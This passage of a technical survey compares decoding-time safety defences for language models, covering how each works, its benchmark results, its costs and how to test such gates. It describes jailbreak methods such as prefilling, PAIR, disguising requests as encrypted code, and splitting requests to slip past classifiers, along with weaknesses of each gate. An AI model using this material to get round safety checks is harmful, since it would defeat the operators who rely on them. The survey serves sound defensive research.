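SafeDecoding made almost no difference. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment. SafeDecoding's expert was trained on complete refusals, with no examples of stopping halfway through a list of instructions. After 20 harmful tokens, both models are likely to continue the list, so the difference between them, q − p, is close to zero, and multiplying it by three doesn't help.

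A separate problem is that SafeDecoding acts for only a short period. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, the paper that presents NGSD, tested SafeDecoding with a small expert trained to break off harmful answers. With 20 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell only from 67% to 58% on Vicuna, but from 49% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes NGSD's advantage to its decoding method rather than its expert, but the Llama result suggests that the expert's training can matter just as much.

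A hosted service can prevent prefilling by not letting users write the start of an answer. It can't prevent answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful without prefilling, such as the one that condemned poaching before explaining how to do it. The served model and the expert may assign the same probabilities at the first two tokens of such an answer. The loop then has nothing to correct, and it has stopped comparing the two models by the time the harmful part begins.

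### A small model that steers and drafts

Speculative safety-aware decoding (SSD) keeps comparing the models throughout the answer. This would take a lot of compute with an expert as large as the served model, so SSD uses TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, as the expert. Wang and colleagues trained it on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

TinyLlama is also the draft model for speculative decoding and writes three tokens at a time. The loop checks each token against the two models' combined probabilities instead of the large model's own.

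The share of drafted tokens that are kept, called the match ratio, also measures risk. The two models often agree on a harmless request, but on a harmful one TinyLlama might draft "I cannot help" while the combined probabilities favour "that has no". SSD computes the ratio after every seven tokens and compares it with a threshold that starts at 0.6. The loop stays in a mild mode with five matches out of seven (0.71) and switches to a strict one with four (0.57).

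The modes differ in α and in the list of allowed tokens. For the Llama 2 models, α is 0.3 in the mild mode and 0.8 in the strict one. The mild mode allows tokens that appear in both models' lists, but it falls back on the large model's list when the shared tokens leave out that model's highest-ranked ones. The strict mode allows every token in either model's top ten. This matters because the large model may rank "I" fiftieth after a long harmful opening. A list of only shared tokens could then exclude "I", and no value of α could make it available.

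SSD always starts in the mild mode and can't switch before the seventh token, but it causes few extra refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it raised Llama 2 7B's rate of wrong refusals from 20.0% to 20.8%, while SafeDecoding raised it to 28.4%. A language model judged the answers to get these rates. When Wang and colleagues searched for refusal phrases instead, the rates were 30.4% for SSD and 65.6% for SafeDecoding, so many SafeDecoding answers probably contained both an apology and useful help.

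SSD also took less time per token than ordinary decoding: 8% less on Vicuna, 11% less on Llama 2 7B and 29% less on Llama 2 13B. An operator who already uses speculative decoding shouldn't expect the same gain, because SSD is more cautious and rejects some drafted tokens that the large model alone would have accepted.

The results on Vicuna are less certain. SSD reduced PAIR's success rate from 80% to 18%, while SafeDecoding reduced it to 4%. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* repeated the test with 20 prefilled tokens and found that 32% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded against SSD, three times the original figure. The two papers' figures for Llama 3.1 8B are close, at 4.9% and 5.9%. Wang and colleagues suspect that TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. An operator therefore has to test each pair of models, even when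 they share a vocabulary.

### One number that decides when to mix

NGSD uses the same kind of small expert and the same formula, but it changes the probabilities only when the two models have disagreed enough. It is therefore a compromise between constant steering and an alarm. The "single neuron" in the paper's title isn't part of the language model. It is one number, v, that the loop updates at every token:

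v = (1 − 1/τ) × old v + I

I is half the sum of the differences between the two models' probabilities, ignoring minus signs. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1. In the burglary example, if the expert gives "Well" 10%, the differences are 36.5 percentage points for "Sure", 35.5 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Well". Half their sum is 36.5 points, so I is 0.365.

Suppose τ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. After one such token, v is 0.365 and nothing happens. After a second, it is 0.18 + 0.365, or about 0.55, so the loop combines the two models for that token and resets v to zero. If the models had agreed on the second token, v would have dropped to 0.18. A single disagreement of 0.6 would have triggered the correction immediately.

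The loop sets α before the answer begins. The served model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 on severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. The overall score is severity averaged with the mean of the two highest other scores, or severity alone if that is higher. For example, a severity of 4 with other scores of 8, 6 and 2 gives (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. An overall score above 5 sets α to 0.9, and any other score sets it to 0.1. NGSD needs this adjustment because no fixed α in the paper's tests gave both high safety and high usefulness.

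The rating can fail in the same way as a classifier that reads only the prompt. If a cleverly worded prompt gets a low score, α stays at 0.1 for the whole answer, and the correction barely changes the probabilities even when it is triggered.

Against an attack that prefilled 20 tokens, NGSD reduced the success rate from 67% to 4% on Vicuna and from 49% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 6%. In the paper's tests, NGSD did better against prefilling than any other method in this group on both models, but SafeDecoding did slightly better against PAIR, with 4%.

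The case for NGSD is weaker on Qwen3-8B, the most recent of the models tested. Only 2.7% of the prefilling attacks worked on it without a defence, and NGSD reduced this to 1.2%. NGSD had a larger effect on PAIR, whose success rate fell from 26% to 8%. But the share of useful answers on FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, fell from 60% to 45%, which is a serious drawback for an operator whose users often ask about medicine or security.

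NGSD saves less computation than its design suggests. The expert has to run at every token so that the loop can measure the disagreement. In a direct comparison, NGSD produced 17.8 tokens per second and SSD 17.0. Rollback methods such as CARE avoid constant steering by checking the answer at intervals and deleting unsafe text.

### Subtracting what a harmful model would write

In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the base model on about 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The generation loop then lowers the probability of tokens that this copy favours.

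For each token, the loop takes the larger of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It then subtracts 99% of this combined value from the served model's probability. With the burglary numbers, and a harmful model that gives "Sure" 90%, "Sorry" 2% and "Well" 8%, the calculation is:

| Token | Served model | Larger probability | Rescaled | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
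| Sure | 66.5% | 90.0% | 72.9% | −5.6% |
| Sorry | 24.5% | 24.5% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| Well | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |

"Sorry" now has the highest value. If the two models' probabilities had matched for every token, the subtraction would have removed 99% of each one and left the order unchanged.

SafeInfer also edits the hidden states. Its code runs the model on about 100 prompts, each with ten examples of harmful questions and safe answers, and averages the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. It then adds half of the resulting vector to the hidden state at layer 9 during every forward pass. This activation edit counts as surgery under a strict definition.

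That edit contributes little. Without the edit or the subtraction, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 20.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The rate was 14.6% with the edit alone, 1.9% with the subtraction alone, and 2.7% with both. On questions about misusing technology, the edit alone made the model slightly more likely to give harmful answers. An operator running Llama 2 could simplify the gate by leaving out the edit and still keep most of the benefit. Mistral 7B was much harder to protect. Even with both parts, it gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the AdvBench requests and 48.3% of the technology questions.

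Banerjee and colleagues also tested SafeInfer on HarmEval, their own benchmark, where it reduced Llama 2's harmful answers from 21.6% to 1.1%. This result is probably too favourable, because they had also used HarmEval to build the vector and train the harmful model. On XSTest, wrong refusals rose from 17.8% to 20.1%. They measured 80.3% for SafeDecoding on the same test, far above either of Wang and colleagues' figures. Results from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when the model and benchmark are the same.

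Contrastive decoding, the general name for subtracting one set of predictions from another, doesn't always need a second model. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that read both images and text. The question "How do I run faster?" is harmless alongside a picture of a park but dangerous alongside one of a cliff edge, and many models hardly take the picture into account.

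Their method, SafeCoDe, runs the same model on the real image and on a copy covered with random noise. It computes

z(real image) − α·z(noisy image)

where z holds the logits. A token that is equally likely with either image loses some of its score, while a token that depends on the picture keeps more of it. A separate judge then classifies the whole scene as safe or unsafe. The loop adds a bonus to refusal tokens in unsafe scenes and subtracts a penalty from them in safe ones, but only for about the first five tokens.

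Because SafeCoDe can also make refusals less likely, it reduced both kinds of error. On Qwen3-VL-32B, correct responses to unsafe scenes in conversation rose from 12.8% to 37.0%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.7% to 6.3%. When Qwen judged the scenes instead of GPT-4o, the figures were 32.7% and 7.7%. The extra steps made the whole process 15% to 24% slower. This is a useful improvement, but the model still responded wrongly to most unsafe scenes.

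### Adding a reward for safety

A loop can also ask a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score, how safe the answer would be with each possible next token. Immune, a defence for models that read images and text, adds this score to the token's log probability:

new score = log p(token) + w·reward(answer so far + token)

In the burglary example, the log probabilities are −0.41 for "Sure", −1.41 for "Sorry" and −2.41 for "Well". Suppose the rewards are −1, 1 and 0, and w is 1. The new scores are −1.41, −0.41 and −2.41, so "Sure" and "Sorry" swap scores and "Sorry" gets a probability of 66.5%.

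Using a reward model has two advantages over mixing two models' probabilities. The reward model can take ordinary text as input, so it doesn't need the served model's vocabulary. An operator can also replace the reward model when the safety rules change, without training a new expert.

*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method reduced the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82%. Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit on their pairs of safe and unsafe scenes, where LLaVA-1.6's overall accuracy was 50.8% without Immune and 49.5% with it. However, they describe Immune as retrieving safety examples from a small memory to guide the answer, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

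The main drawback is the number of scores required. Immune scores ten candidate tokens at each step, so a 200-token answer needs 2,000 scores. In the developers' measurements, the average response time on LLaVA-1.6 rose from 3.5 to 4.9 seconds.

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, to score four million tokens in existing conversations, then trained a copy of it to predict these scores one token in advance. With four candidate answers and five possible next tokens for each, an ordinary reward model needs 20 calls per step, while theirs needs four.

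Saffron-1 uses these scores in a version of beam search with N partial answers. At each step, it considers only tokens that are likely enough under the served model, then keeps the N continuations with the highest safety scores, regardless of their probabilities.

In a test on Llama 3 8B with ten prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 89.7% to 40.9%. Generating several complete answers and choosing the safest, with the same amount of computation, left it at 58.2%. In a separate test of different values of N, the rate was 82.7% for N = 1 and 33.6% for N = 64. SSD and NGSD gave much stronger protection against the same kind of attack, although the comparison is rough because the models and judges differed.

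The answers in these tests had at most 32 new tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about harm that begins later, such as in the third paragraph. Qiu and colleagues also took their examples of answer quality from harmful requests, so it remains unclear how much the method would worsen answers for ordinary users.

Saffron-1 bans tokens that never appeared in the reward model's training data, because the model's scores for them are unreliable. Many of these tokens are from languages other than English, so a user who asks for an onion soup recipe in Thai might get a poor answer or none at all.

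Qiu and colleagues write that their approach applies only to closed models, but it also applies when a company hosts an open-weights model, because the company's users can't change the generation loop either.

### Are the weights really untouched?

All these methods leave the served model's weights file unchanged, but most add something that an operator has to train, store and update.

| Method | What somebody has to train | Must it share the served model's vocabulary? | Extra work during generation |
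|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A LoRA copy of the served model | Yes | A second full-size pass for two tokens |
| SSD | A small expert | Yes | A small-model pass for each drafted token, but fewer large-model passes |
| NGSD | A small expert | Yes | A prompt rating, then a small-model pass for every token |
| SafeInfer | A harmful copy of the base model | Yes | A second full-size pass for every token |
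| SafeCoDe | Nothing | It uses the served model itself | A scene check and a second pass for about five tokens |
| Immune | A safety reward model | No | About ten reward scores for every token |
| Saffron-1 | A reward model that scores all next tokens | Yes | N parallel answers, with one reward call for each at every token |

The two models must share a vocabulary because the loop combines their scores token by token. If token 500 is "lock" in one model and "onion" in the other, adding their probabilities for that token is meaningless. Wang and colleagues therefore used TinyLlama with Llama 2 but needed Llama 3.2 1B for Llama 3.1 8B. A host that switches to a new model family has to train and test a new expert.

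Leaving the weights alone also doesn't guarantee that the model will work as well as before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% by itself and 75.2% with SSD. Training the same safety behaviour directly into the large model reduced the score to 10.3%. A drop that large suggests a poor training recipe, so it isn't strong evidence against changing weights in general. But it does show a practical advantage of a separate expert. If the expert damages the answers, the operator can immediately lower α or switch the expert off, whereas after bad retraining they have to restore an earlier copy of the model.

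## What can a gate do once it has raised an alarm?

The simplest action is to end the answer. It takes one line in a stopping criterion and saves the computation that the rest of the answer would have used. It also works equally well on every model, because it doesn't depend on what the model would write next.

The drawback is that a false alarm cuts off a harmless answer, such as one explaining how to prevent an overdose. Most of the more elaborate actions try to make false alarms less disruptive by correcting the answer instead of ending it.

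An answer that ends at "First find a window that has no" also looks like a technical fault. The application should add its own fixed message so the user knows what happened.

### Forcing the first words of a refusal

RefusalGate forces a complete refusal, while *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, forces only the first one or two tokens. Its gate checks the prompt before the answer begins. If the prompt looks unsafe, the loop starts the answer with fixed tokens, such as "Sorry", and the model writes the rest. Unlike a stock sentence, the refusal can then fit the question.

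The check uses gradients, which developers normally compute only in training. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given answer. The gate computes one gradient for the answer "Sure" and another for "Sorry", and compares both with the average gradients of ten known unsafe prompts. It compares only the parts of the model where the gradients of unsafe prompts resemble each other much more than they resemble those of safe prompts. It raises an alarm if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

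The gate doesn't change the weights, but it needs extra memory and a backward pass, which serving engines don't normally run. The check delayed the first token by about 15 milliseconds.

The paper's summary reports 52% fewer false alarms than GradSafe, an earlier method that uses only "Sure". This is true on XSTest, where false alarms fell from 7.1% to 3.3% but the share of successful attacks rose from 5% to 9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

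The attack success rates are also too low. They equal the share of unsafe prompts that the detector missed, which assumes that every forced opening leads to a refusal. But in SafeDecoding's tests, some answers first refused and then complied, and Gradient-Controlled Decoding does not intervene after the second token. Forcing the whole refusal removes this risk.

### A sentence the user never sees

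SafeNudge keeps the answer going. When its detector raises an alarm, the loop discards the newest token and inserts a hidden sentence that apologises for an unsafe answer and promises a safe one. It then repeats the last few visible words, so that the next word fits what is on the user's screen. With three repeated words, the burglar's answer might look like this:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Visible to the user | First find a window that has no |
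| Input to the model | First find a window that has no [hidden sentence] that has no |
| Possible continuation | working lock and get it repaired |

In a published example, the request was for a website that promotes conspiracy theories. The gate acted after the words "for the purpose of", and the answer continued with "education and exposure", then described a site that debunks such theories.

This action needs a custom loop, or at least a program that removes the hidden sentence and the repeated words before the user receives the text.

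Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on Llama 3.1 8B with 260 harmful requests. They forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a", to imitate a successful jailbreak. A guard model called WildGuard judged 78.8% of the answers unsafe without a gate and 45.0% unsafe with SafeNudge using a small probe as its detector. With WildGuard as the detector, the rate was 41.5%, which is probably too low because the same model triggered the gate and judged the answers. When Llama Guard judged the answers instead, the probe did slightly better, with 25.0% judged unsafe compared with 27.3% for the WildGuard detector.

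The probe moderately reduced the score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 60.8% to 55.0%.

Many answers remained unsafe, partly because SafeNudge inserts only one sentence per answer. If the model continues with the harmful instructions after that, the gate does nothing more. An operator could easily improve on this by ending the answer at the second alarm.

### Inserting a doubt into the reasoning

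Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many applications show these steps to the user. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds to these steps a sentence that begins with "Wait" and ends with "should I even be answering this?" The method has no alarm and adds the sentence for every request, including harmless ones.

The loop chooses where to insert the sentence using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Within a window of at most 25 tokens, it finds the token that later tokens draw on most. This token often marks the point where the model has finished restating the question and starts to work on it. An 8-billion-parameter model fulfilled 16% of unsafe requests when the sentence was inserted there, compared with 45% when it was inserted after the first sentence of the reasoning and 24% when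 it was inserted at the very beginning. Inserting it at the very beginning also made the model far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

After the insertion, the loop samples ten continuations and keeps the one whose tokens draw most on the inserted sentence. On a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 series, the average rate of harmful final answers across six tests fell from 46.4% to 4.6%. Generation took only 5% longer, but average accuracy on three knowledge and mathematics tests fell from 71.6% to 67.5%. The effect was much weaker on the larger QwQ-32B, which fulfilled 36.4% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 52.3% without the method.

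### Deleting the text and trying again

An inserted sentence leaves the harmful opening in place, and the model may continue from it. Rollback removes the opening first.

In a pilot study for *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a gate intervenes at every token. They used contrastive decoding, subtracting the logits of an uncensored copy of Qwen2.5-7B from those of the standard model. At full strength, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%. But on requests that the standard model had already answered safely, the quality score fell from 64.5 to almost zero. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to its own.

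The subtraction probably explains much of the collapse. The two models give similar logits on a harmless request. If the logits were identical, subtracting one set from the other would leave zero for every token, so "lock" would be as likely as "onion" in a soup recipe.

CARE therefore intervenes only after an alarm. In the main test, it worked as follows:

1. The loop keeps the newest 40 tokens in a buffer, hidden from the user. The first token appears on the screen when the 41st arrives.
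2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard finds the text safe, generation continues.
4. If the guard finds it unsafe, the loop deletes the buffer and returns the KV cache to its state 40 tokens earlier.
5. The loop fills the buffer again with a corrective method, and the guard checks the new text.
6. If the new text is also unsafe, the loop tries again, up to a limit of five interventions.

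Each token stays in the buffer for 40 steps, so the guard checks it twice before the user sees it. The second check has at least 20 later tokens for context and can change the first result in either direction, but any alarm still causes a rollback.

The following trace uses a buffer of eight tokens and a check every four. Each word is one token, and the text is invented.

| Answer length | Visible to the user | In the buffer | Guard's result |
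|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Most houses have more than one way in | Safe |
| 12 | Most houses have more | than one way in First find a window | Safe |
| 16 | Most houses have more than one way in | First find a window that has no lock | Unsafe |
| 8, after the rollback | Most houses have more than one way in | Empty | No check |
| 16, second attempt | Most houses have more than one way in | oh I'm sorry, I just realized that this | Safe |

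The simplest way to refill the buffer is to sample again, but this reduced the share of harmful answers only from 12.28% to 10.06%, so about 82% of them remained. If each of five attempts had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would be 0.82^(1/5), or about 96%. The model tends to return to the same instructions because the question and the visible text haven't changed.

Hu and colleagues instead have the model criticise itself. The loop sends it a separate prompt with the question, the flagged answer and an instruction to begin its reply with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The loop then puts the criticism at the start of the new buffer. If the criticism is shorter than 40 tokens, the model continues from it, and if it is longer, the loop keeps only the first 40.

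| How the loop refills the buffer | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Adding a safety reward | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding at full strength | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Contrastive decoding ruined the answers when it ran all the time, but it was usable when the loop applied it only to flagged passages. Self-criticism gave about the same safety and better quality. The 57-token wait, which includes the 40 tokens before anything appears, takes a little over a second at 50 tokens per second.

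The safety figures need some caution because the guard that triggers the rollback also scored the final answers. If it misses an unsafe answer, it doesn't trigger a rollback, and it scores the answer as safe. The remaining 4.53% are therefore probably mostly answers for which the guard raised an alarm but every attempt failed.

Deleting more text worked better than retrying more times. With a 20-token buffer, the harmful share levelled off at around 4.5%, even when the loop could try up to 28 times. With a single attempt and larger buffers, it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. A short rollback can leave the beginning of the harmful instructions in place, and the loop can't delete words the user has already seen. If "Here is how to get in:" is on the screen, every new attempt has to continue from those words.

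### Rollback without a guard model

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), a method in which the served model checks its own text. Every 32 tokens, the generation loop pauses and builds a prompt that presents the answer so far as text to check and ends with "is". It then compares the model's probabilities for "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the loop returns to the last checkpoint that passed and either samples again or gives a fixed safe answer.

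Most of the benefit came from the first check. On HExPHI, a benchmark of harmful requests with harmful answer openings, the violation rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 77.5% to 11.1% with one check and to 5.9% with checks until the end of the answer. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

However, the model can reject only the harmful requests it detects. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a harmful request as an encrypted programming task, still succeeded 60.5% of the time with unlimited checks, down from 96.4%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 31.5% with PSR but 0% with PromptGuard, a small detector that reads only the prompt. Checking the prompt as well seems to address this weakness with little extra compute.

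The tests of PSR used greedy decoding, which always produces the same continuation from the same text. Generating again from a checkpoint would recreate the flagged passage, so PSR's results presumably came mostly from the fixed safe answer. If so, they are mainly evidence for stopping generation. An operator who uses greedy decoding and wants a different second attempt has to change something first, for example by turning on sampling or inserting a corrective sentence.

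To save time on harmless requests, Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a request needs. On a set of harmless dialogues, this method took 4,000 seconds, compared with 4,822 for one fixed check per answer. In a separate prefilling test, attacks succeeded 8% of the time instead of 10%.

### Switching on an adapter

Ma and colleagues trained SafeRI's switchable adapter, a borderline case of model surgery, to switch from a harmful answer to a safe one partway through. To make the training examples, they cut harmful answers just before the first risky token, then added a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The adapter learned to write both additions.

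They also compared the usual eight tokens with other durations on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Adapter stays on for | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| 4 tokens | 88.84 | 65.00 |
| 8 tokens | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| 12 tokens | 86.54 | 67.07 |

Four tokens of a safety adapter give a benefit of more than two points but 12 give none, which is hard to explain. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, and eight may not be the best number for another model. The gain was also smaller on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, where average safety rose by 0.78 points while the XSTest score fell by about four.

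### When the model no longer refuses

A forced "Sorry", a hidden sentence and a self-criticism all make a refusal more likely, but the model still has to write it, and the makers of uncensored models have trained out the tendency to refuse. This matters to a host that wants some limits but chooses an uncensored model because the standard one refuses too much, for example on a site for crime writers.

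Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, the first version of the SafeNudge paper, measured the difference. With Llama Guard as the judge, SafeNudge reduced unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0% on the standard Llama model, but only from 82.7% to 72.3% on an uncensored version. The later version of the paper adds results with WildGuard as the judge, and the contrast is even larger:

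| Method | Unsafe answers, standard model | Unsafe answers, uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78.8% | 98.5% |
| SafeNudge with a probe | 45.0% | 93.5% |
| SafeNudge with WildGuard | 41.5% | 93.5% |
| Replacing the finished answer | 21.5% | 35.0% |

The detector is probably not at fault. The developers trained the probe on the standard model's answers, but SafeNudge did no better with WildGuard, which reads ordinary text. WildGuard also classified 93.5% of the resulting answers as unsafe, so it very likely raised alarms while the model was writing them. The model continued with the harmful instructions after the hidden sentence.

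A short calculation separates the two sources of failure. Let m be the share of harmful answers that the detector misses, and c the share of alarms after which the model writes a harmful answer anyway. Then

unsafe with the gate = unsafe without it × [m + (1 − m)·c]

If the probe misses 10% on both models, the results in the table give a c of about 52% for the standard model and 94% for the uncensored one. A gate that stops the answer has a c of zero, apart from harmful text it has already released. With the same detector, it would leave about 8% of the standard model's answers unsafe and 10% of the uncensored model's.

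The last row of the table supports this. In that test, the model judged its own finished answer, and a refusal replaced any answer it judged unsafe. This removed almost two thirds of the uncensored model's unsafe answers. Training had removed most of its tendency to refuse but much less of its ability to recognise harm. However, its IFEval score fell from 60.0% to 45.8%, probably because it also rejected many harmless answers. A separate guard model doesn't depend on the served model's training, so it is the safer choice here.

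PSR's results on a base model, which has had no chat or safety training, support the same conclusion. Violations on HExPHI fell from 89.4% to 5.5%. On AdvBench, however, the violation rate was still 16.2%, compared with 0.5% for the chat version, so the base model was apparently worse at recognising harm. A base model is also an easier case than a model trained to comply.

The other methods lack a comparable test. Hu and colleagues ran CARE only on a standard Qwen model. Its self-criticism would probably have the same weakness as SafeNudge, and contrastive decoding would have little to subtract if the served model were itself uncensored. SafeRI might do better because its adapter is separately trained to break off an answer, but Ma and colleagues tested it only on models that still refuse. For an uncensored model, the operator should stop the answer or force a complete refusal.

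### When every attempt fails

If CARE uses up its attempts without producing safe text, it continues the answer. The user can then receive a passage that the guard has just classified as unsafe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a hard refusal to future work, but it takes only a few lines:

```
after each guard check:
    if the text is safe:
        continue generating
    delete the buffer and rewind the cache
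    if attempts < 5:
        attempts = attempts + 1
        generate a corrected buffer
    else:
        send a fixed refusal
        end the answer
```

The counter should cover the whole answer. If it reset after every safe passage, a long answer could trigger dozens of rollbacks, and an attacker could send prompts that keep the server busy. With five attempts of 40 tokens each, the extra work is at most 200 tokens.

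The loop should take the same exit if the guard crashes or doesn't respond in time. As with RefusalGate, the last tokens need a final check before the loop releases them.

A fixed refusal does more harm when the alarm is false, but by this point the guard has rejected the original text and five replacements. If harmless requests often reach the limit, the operator should adjust the guard or its threshold instead of letting flagged text through.

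### What the user has already seen

With a buffer, the user never sees the deleted passage but can still notice the correction. In the trace, "Most houses have more than one way in" stays on the screen, followed by a pause and a sudden apology. At 50 tokens per second, five attempts with a 40-token buffer would cause a pause of about four seconds.

The apology in CARE's self-criticism can confuse a user who has done nothing wrong. The prompt for the criticism describes the request as harmful, so after a false alarm, a user who asked for a soup recipe might find an apology in the middle of it. An operator can avoid this by hiding the criticism, as SafeNudge hides the sentence it inserts, and showing only the text that follows.

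Without a buffer, the user has read everything up to the alarm. SafeNudge withholds only the flagged token, and SafeRI withholds nothing. A website can erase the text from the screen, but this doesn't help if the user has already copied it or receives the tokens through their own program. Buffering is therefore worth the wait when a few sentences could do serious harm. For insults or mild profanity, a short buffer may be enough, or none may be needed.

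Deleted or interrupted text can also affect the next reply, because chat applications usually send the whole conversation back to the model with each message. If the history still contains "First find a window that has no", the user can write "continue", and the model receives the harmful opening again. A hidden sentence offers no protection if the application saves only the visible text, because the model no longer receives that sentence. The operator should replace the flagged passage in the stored conversation with the refusal.

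## How much safety does a gate add, and at what cost?

Suppose a company adds RefusalGate to its chatbot, sends it 100 harmful requests and gets 90 refusals. The gate may have contributed nothing, because the model might have refused the same 90 requests without it. The gate might also refuse harmless requests, such as how to make onion soup.

### What a fair test needs

To measure how much safety the gate adds, the company has to send the same requests to the same model with the gate on and off, and compare the results. It also has to send harmless requests and count how many the gate refuses, because a gate that refuses everything would stop every attack.

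The harmless test requests should include both ordinary ones and ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about testing the locks on one's own house, because a gate can block the two kinds at very different rates. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on plainly written requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones and 78 of 100 harmless ones chosen to look harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, 1 and 10 respectively.

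Measuring a low error rate takes many requests. If a gate wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, a test with 100 harmless requests has a 90% chance of showing no errors. If a gate blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests, we can be about 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of them in general.

The attacks should target the gate as well as the model. Si and colleagues generated attack prompts once and reused them against every defence in their study, but a real attacker would keep changing a prompt until it worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which people attacked guarded Claude models for a bounty. Attackers got past an older system, which checked prompts and answers separately, by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by making the model answer in disguised language. Anthropic then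 switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, although a rate based on two cases is very uncertain.

Tricks like these can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. So a test should measure how useful a harmful answer is, not only whether the model gave one.

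The measured attack success rate also depends on who scores the answers. When Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge the same stored answers, the rates differed by a factor of two to four, but all four judges agreed on whether a defence helped. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Finally, the company should measure speed with as many simultaneous users as it expects, because a gate that adds no noticeable delay in a test with one user can push a busy server past its limit. In *Bench360* (2025), response times rose rapidly once a GPU reached its limit, which on two smaller GPUs usually happened between 16 and 32 simulated users.

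### Whose refusal was it?

Zhang and colleagues counted a guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals. Their guards check the prompt, and if a guard blocks it, the program returns a fixed sentence without running the model. They counted exact copies of that sentence as blocks, then used a judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining answers.

In one test, WildGuard protected a model called InternVL3-8B against 100 harmful requests disguised as programming tasks:

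| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The guard blocked the prompt | 28 |
| The model refused | 21 |
| The model refused but also gave harmful help | 13 |
| The model gave harmful help without refusing | 35 |
| Neither a refusal nor harmful help | 3 |

The model refused 21 + 13 = 34 times, so the guard's share of all refusals was

28 / (28 + 34) = 45%

The table also shows that 13 + 35 = 48 attacks succeeded with the guard. Without it, 57 succeeded. The guard blocked 28 prompts but reduced successful attacks by only nine, so about 19 of the blocked attacks would probably have failed anyway. With 100 requests, the drop of nine could itself be due to chance. In three similar tests with another model or another disguise, attack success fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

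The guard's share depends heavily on the input it receives. When Zhang and colleagues put the harmful request in an image, WildGuard received only a harmless placeholder text and blocked nothing, so its share was 0%. InternVL3 still refused 91 of the 100 requests by itself, so reporting only this total would have made the guard look excellent. On Pixtral-12B, which refuses less, 59% of the image attacks succeeded with the guard and 60% without it.

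The share rose to 99% when the testers gave the guard the original request instead of the disguised one. WildGuard then blocked 98 of 100 prompts, and only 1% of attacks succeeded. A deployed guard would not have this advantage, because the attacker sends only the disguised version. Testers can easily make this mistake because a widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues found no published result inflated by this error.

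All these guards check the input, so the percentages don't apply to gates in the decoding loop. An input guard runs before the model, so the requests it blocks include some that the model would have refused anyway. RefusalGate checks the answer, which usually contains nothing to flag when the model refuses, so its alarms should overlap less with the model's own refusals. It may also catch a disguised request if the model answers in plain language.

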